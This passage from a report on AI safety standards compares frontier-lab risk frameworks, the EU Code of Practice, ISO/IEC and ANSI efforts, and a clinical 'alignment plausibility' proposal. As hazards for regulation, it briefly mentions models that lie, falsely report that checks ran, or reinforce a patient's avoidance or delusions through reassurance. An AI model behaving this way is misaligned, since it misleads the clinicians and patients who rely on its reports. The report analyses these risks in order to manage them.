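California's Senate Bill 53, a 2025 state law that METR quotes, requires large developers to write, publish and comply with such a framework for their frontier models. They must describe how they set and assess the thresholds they use to determine whether a model "has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk". This clause again starts from capabilities, and it leaves the choice of thresholds to the developer. A developer could therefore satisfy it by accurately describing a badly chosen threshold.

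### Comparing the frameworks with established standards

The Oxford-led study of 2025 compared the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta with ISO 31000, ISO/IEC 23894, ISO/IEC Guide 51 and ISO 14971, the risk management standard for medical devices. Its lead author, Marta Ziosi, was also a vice-chair for the safety chapter of the EU Code.

They found that the companies mostly begin with a fixed list of risks, whereas the standards give a procedure for finding them. OpenAI, for example, considers a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what already exists, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. These criteria keep the list short, but they also make it easy to miss harm that builds up slowly, such as a delusion that a chatbot reinforces over several months, and harm that is serious for one patient but not on a catastrophic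 scale.

Aviation limits catastrophic failures to less than one per billion flight hours, or about one in 114,000 years of continuous flight. The AI companies' thresholds also fall short here, because they mostly describe a scenario to avoid without stating how likely it is, even relative to other scenarios. It is therefore unclear whether the same tier number means the same amount of risk for weapons as for AI research. Ziosi and colleagues also found it unclear how the companies turn evaluation results into estimates of likelihood or severity.

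Medical device makers also have to be more careful when they reuse evidence. Under ISO 14971, a company can reuse the risk analysis of a similar device only after systematically evaluating how the differences could affect hazardous situations. Some AI companies compare a new model with an earlier one to decide which tests to run, but Ziosi and colleagues couldn't tell whether those companies evaluate the differences this way. Under the EU Code's test for a "similarly safe or safer" model, the new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible or immaterial increases, and the developer must know of no difference, including in propensities, that would materially increase the risk. This test is reasonable for weapons knowledge, where a lower score usually means less danger. Without the second condition, it would be a poor test for honesty, because a less capable model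 can still lie more often.

AI companies follow some practices that general risk standards rarely include. They use early signs of a dangerous capability to decide when to test more thoroughly, and they give models tools during testing to see what a customer might get them to do. The standards also rarely cover stress-testing by outsiders. Researchers have largely not explored how well fault trees, HAZOP and other established techniques find the risks of frontier AI.

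Ziosi and colleagues' recommendations amount to an outline for a future standard. Developers would define a model's scope and expected uses, justify their thresholds, and tie each threshold to severity and likelihood so that tiers are comparable across risks. They would assess the risk before and after adding safeguards and explain how they weigh the remaining risk. This would provide much of the causal path and the integrity target, but not the likelihoods, which Khlaaf left as an open problem and which are especially hard to estimate for events that have never happened.

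The 2026 Oxford paper by Ziosi and colleagues sorts the remaining problems without proposing solutions. It separates those where experts disagree, those where AI practice conflicts with established risk management, and those where companies fail to do what everyone agrees on. It also cites a proposal by Campos and colleagues (2025) for an integrated risk management framework adapted from nuclear power and aviation. Both industries set numerical limits for accidents, so a framework modelled on them would at least show where AI lacks such limits.

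### Two projects at an early stage

A US standard may take up some of these recommendations. In June 2026, *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), from the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), invited companies, officials, academics and civil society groups to join a new project, *Framework for Managing Unique Risks from Frontier AI* (594202x). INCITS, a body that ANSI accredits, is running the project. The framework is meant to cover the whole risk management process for the most advanced general-purpose systems.

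The announcement gives advanced cyber threats and biological threats as examples and doesn't mention honesty or corrigibility. Limiting the work to "unique" risks could also exclude many risks that frontier models share with other systems. For example, a false report that an interaction check ran is dangerous in a hospital whether it comes from a frontier model, an older model or a faulty database.

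Singapore has proposed an international standard for testing generative AI, ISO/IEC 42119-8. An ISO and IEC committee considered it at a meeting in April 2026, according to IDM's *Singapore pushes global GenAI testing benchmark* (2026). The standard would standardise benchmarking and red teaming so that organisations could reproduce and compare each other's results.

That would strengthen the evidence for a trace without affecting the other links. Two laboratories that run the same honesty benchmark in the same way should get similar scores, but those scores would not measure how often patients are hurt. A common method could still help the hospital compare test results for two suppliers' assistants without first working out how each company had run its tests.

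### Alignment plausibility in healthcare

In *Alignment Plausibility*, Williams, Zannone and Mateen (2026) propose regulating the alignment of language models that people use for mental health support. They argue that companies have mostly reacted to visible crises such as suicide, and have paid less attention to harm that develops over weeks, such as dependency or the reinforcement of distorted beliefs.

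One proposal is modelled on how society makes human therapists safe. Therapists follow professional codes, train for years and have supervisors. The equivalents for an AI product would be an explicit statement of its values, training that instils them, and monitoring after release that detects when the product drifts from them. The developer would have to show, with evidence from before and after release, that these fit together and are consistent with good outcomes.

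The model for this is biological plausibility. A company seeking approval for a health product explains how the product is supposed to work, such as how a cuffless blood pressure monitor picks up light signals that track blood flow. The explanation supports the clinical results by making it less likely that they are a coincidence.

The proposal meets one of the safety engineers' main demands because it applies to a product with a defined use, patient group and set of controls. Williams and colleagues would also replace general principles with a "clinical constitution" of much more specific ones. Under it, a model might, for example, refuse to give reassurance that would reinforce avoidance.

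Most of a trace can be built on that rule. Suppose a user is afraid to leave home and asks a therapy chatbot every day whether it is fine to stay in. The chatbot always agrees, the user stops going out altogether, and the anxiety disorder gets worse. The trace then has a harm to health and a path to it. Clinicians could check the requirement by reading simulated conversations that last several weeks. But nobody can set a target for how many reassuring replies the chatbot may give, because nobody knows how many it takes to make such a patient worse.

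Williams and colleagues would mostly let developers choose the metrics and don't think regulators need to prescribe them. They acknowledge that the science of measuring alignment is far less mature than physiology, but see this as a reason to adopt the standard now and create pressure for better methods. That argument has some merit, but regulators could end up approving products because the explanation of why they should work is convincing. Drugs with a plausible mechanism regularly fail in trials, and a therapy chatbot could have an excellent constitution and still make its users worse. Williams and colleagues do ask for evidence that the system conforms to its values in practice, but this is weaker than evidence that patients get better, unless conforming to those values is known to help patients.

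The proposal has no official status, but regulators are beginning to face the problem. Australia's medicines regulator says that a general-purpose AI system may be a medical device if people use it for a medical purpose. Developers can either stop people from using their products for health support or show that the products are safe for that use.

### The five links compared

| Document | Named harm | Causal path | Checkable requirement | Integrity target | Evidence |
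|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC TS 22440 (draft), used with IEC 61508 | Injury, or damage to property or the environment | From the hazard analysis | One for each safety function | A failure rate and a SIL | Tests and reviews adapted to AI |
| ISO/IEC 42001 and 23894 | Any effect on the organisation's objectives | From sources of risk to consequences | The organisation decides | The organisation's own criteria | Monitoring and review |
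| prEN 18228 (draft) | Harm to health, safety or fundamental rights | From hazards to risks | Controls for each unacceptable risk | The provider's own criteria | Monitoring of the controls |
| EU Code of Practice | Large-scale harm to health, safety, security, rights or society | One for each systemic risk, but not for each propensity | Safeguards, and a specification of intended behaviour | Capability tiers, with no required failure rate | Evaluations, outside testers and incident reports |
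| Company frameworks, compulsory in California for large developers | Mostly severe or catastrophic harm | Threat models, in varying detail | Safeguards at each threshold | Capability thresholds, mostly without a failure rate | Mainly evaluations |
| Alignment plausibility (proposal) | Harm to a patient's health, including slow harm | A general argument from values and training to outcomes | Specific clinical values | None | The developer's choice of measures |

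Only the first row has a full integrity target, taken from IEC 61508. That row also depends most on knowing the application. The rows for the EU Code and the company frameworks, which cover general-purpose models directly, use a capability threshold instead of a failure rate.

### When nobody knows the uses

Those thresholds make sense because a developer has to decide whether to release a model before most customers have decided what to do with it. The developer can't analyse the hazards of those uses yet, but it can measure what the model can do. Those measurements can support one of the few safety arguments that don't depend on how the model is used. If every foreseeable path to a biological attack requires the model to give expert help with a particular step, and the model can't give that help, none of those paths can work.

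Propensities don't offer the same certainty, because a model that has never lied in tests might still lie later. The argument for examining them is that they carry over into the products built on the model. If a base model tends to report checks that never ran, a hospital's assistant and a crisis helpline built on it may both inherit the tendency. Neither can retrain the base model, so only the developer can address the shared cause. Some harm could also happen inside the developer's company, before there is any customer to do a hazard analysis.

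The safety engineers reply, as Khlaaf and Dobbe did, that nobody can judge a disposition safe or unsafe without knowing the application. They could add that developers know more about uses than the argument suggests. Ziosi and colleagues point out that a company's internal uses of its own model are well defined, and that it can learn about other uses through contracts and monitoring. Under the EU Code, developers already have to match their tests to the expected uses and keep a description of how, as far as they know, customers have built the model into other systems.

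Some invented numbers show how far partial knowledge could go. A developer decides to tolerate ten serious injuries a year from a model that people use 100 million times a day. It knows the purpose of 90% of those uses, and the hazard analyses for them predict four injuries a year. The other 10 million uses a day come to 3.65 billion a year and may cause six injuries, so the tolerable rate is

6 / 3,650,000,000, or about one injury in 600 million uses

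By the earlier rule (three divided by the number of trials), about 1.8 billion uses without an injury would support that rate at 95% confidence. Real use would reach that number in six months, but it would support the rate only if the developer heard about every injury. A patient who doesn't know that an AI model checked the dose can't report its involvement.

The argument from capabilities works only while the model lacks the capability, and models keep improving. For some uses it never works. Williams and colleagues point out that a model that can hold a conversation with a distressed person is by its nature able to say something harmful. Once a model has the capability, the developer has to rely on safeguards or on the model's dispositions, and how well those have to work depends on the use.

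Developers and deployers could divide this work if developers shared their assumptions along with the model. Suppose a developer tested its model's reports only on tasks lasting less than an hour, and a hospital runs an assistant built on that model continuously through a night shift. A hospital engineer who saw that the developer had assumed short tasks could restart the assistant every hour or ask for longer tests. If the assumption appears only in a confidential report to the AI Office, the engineer has no reason to do either.
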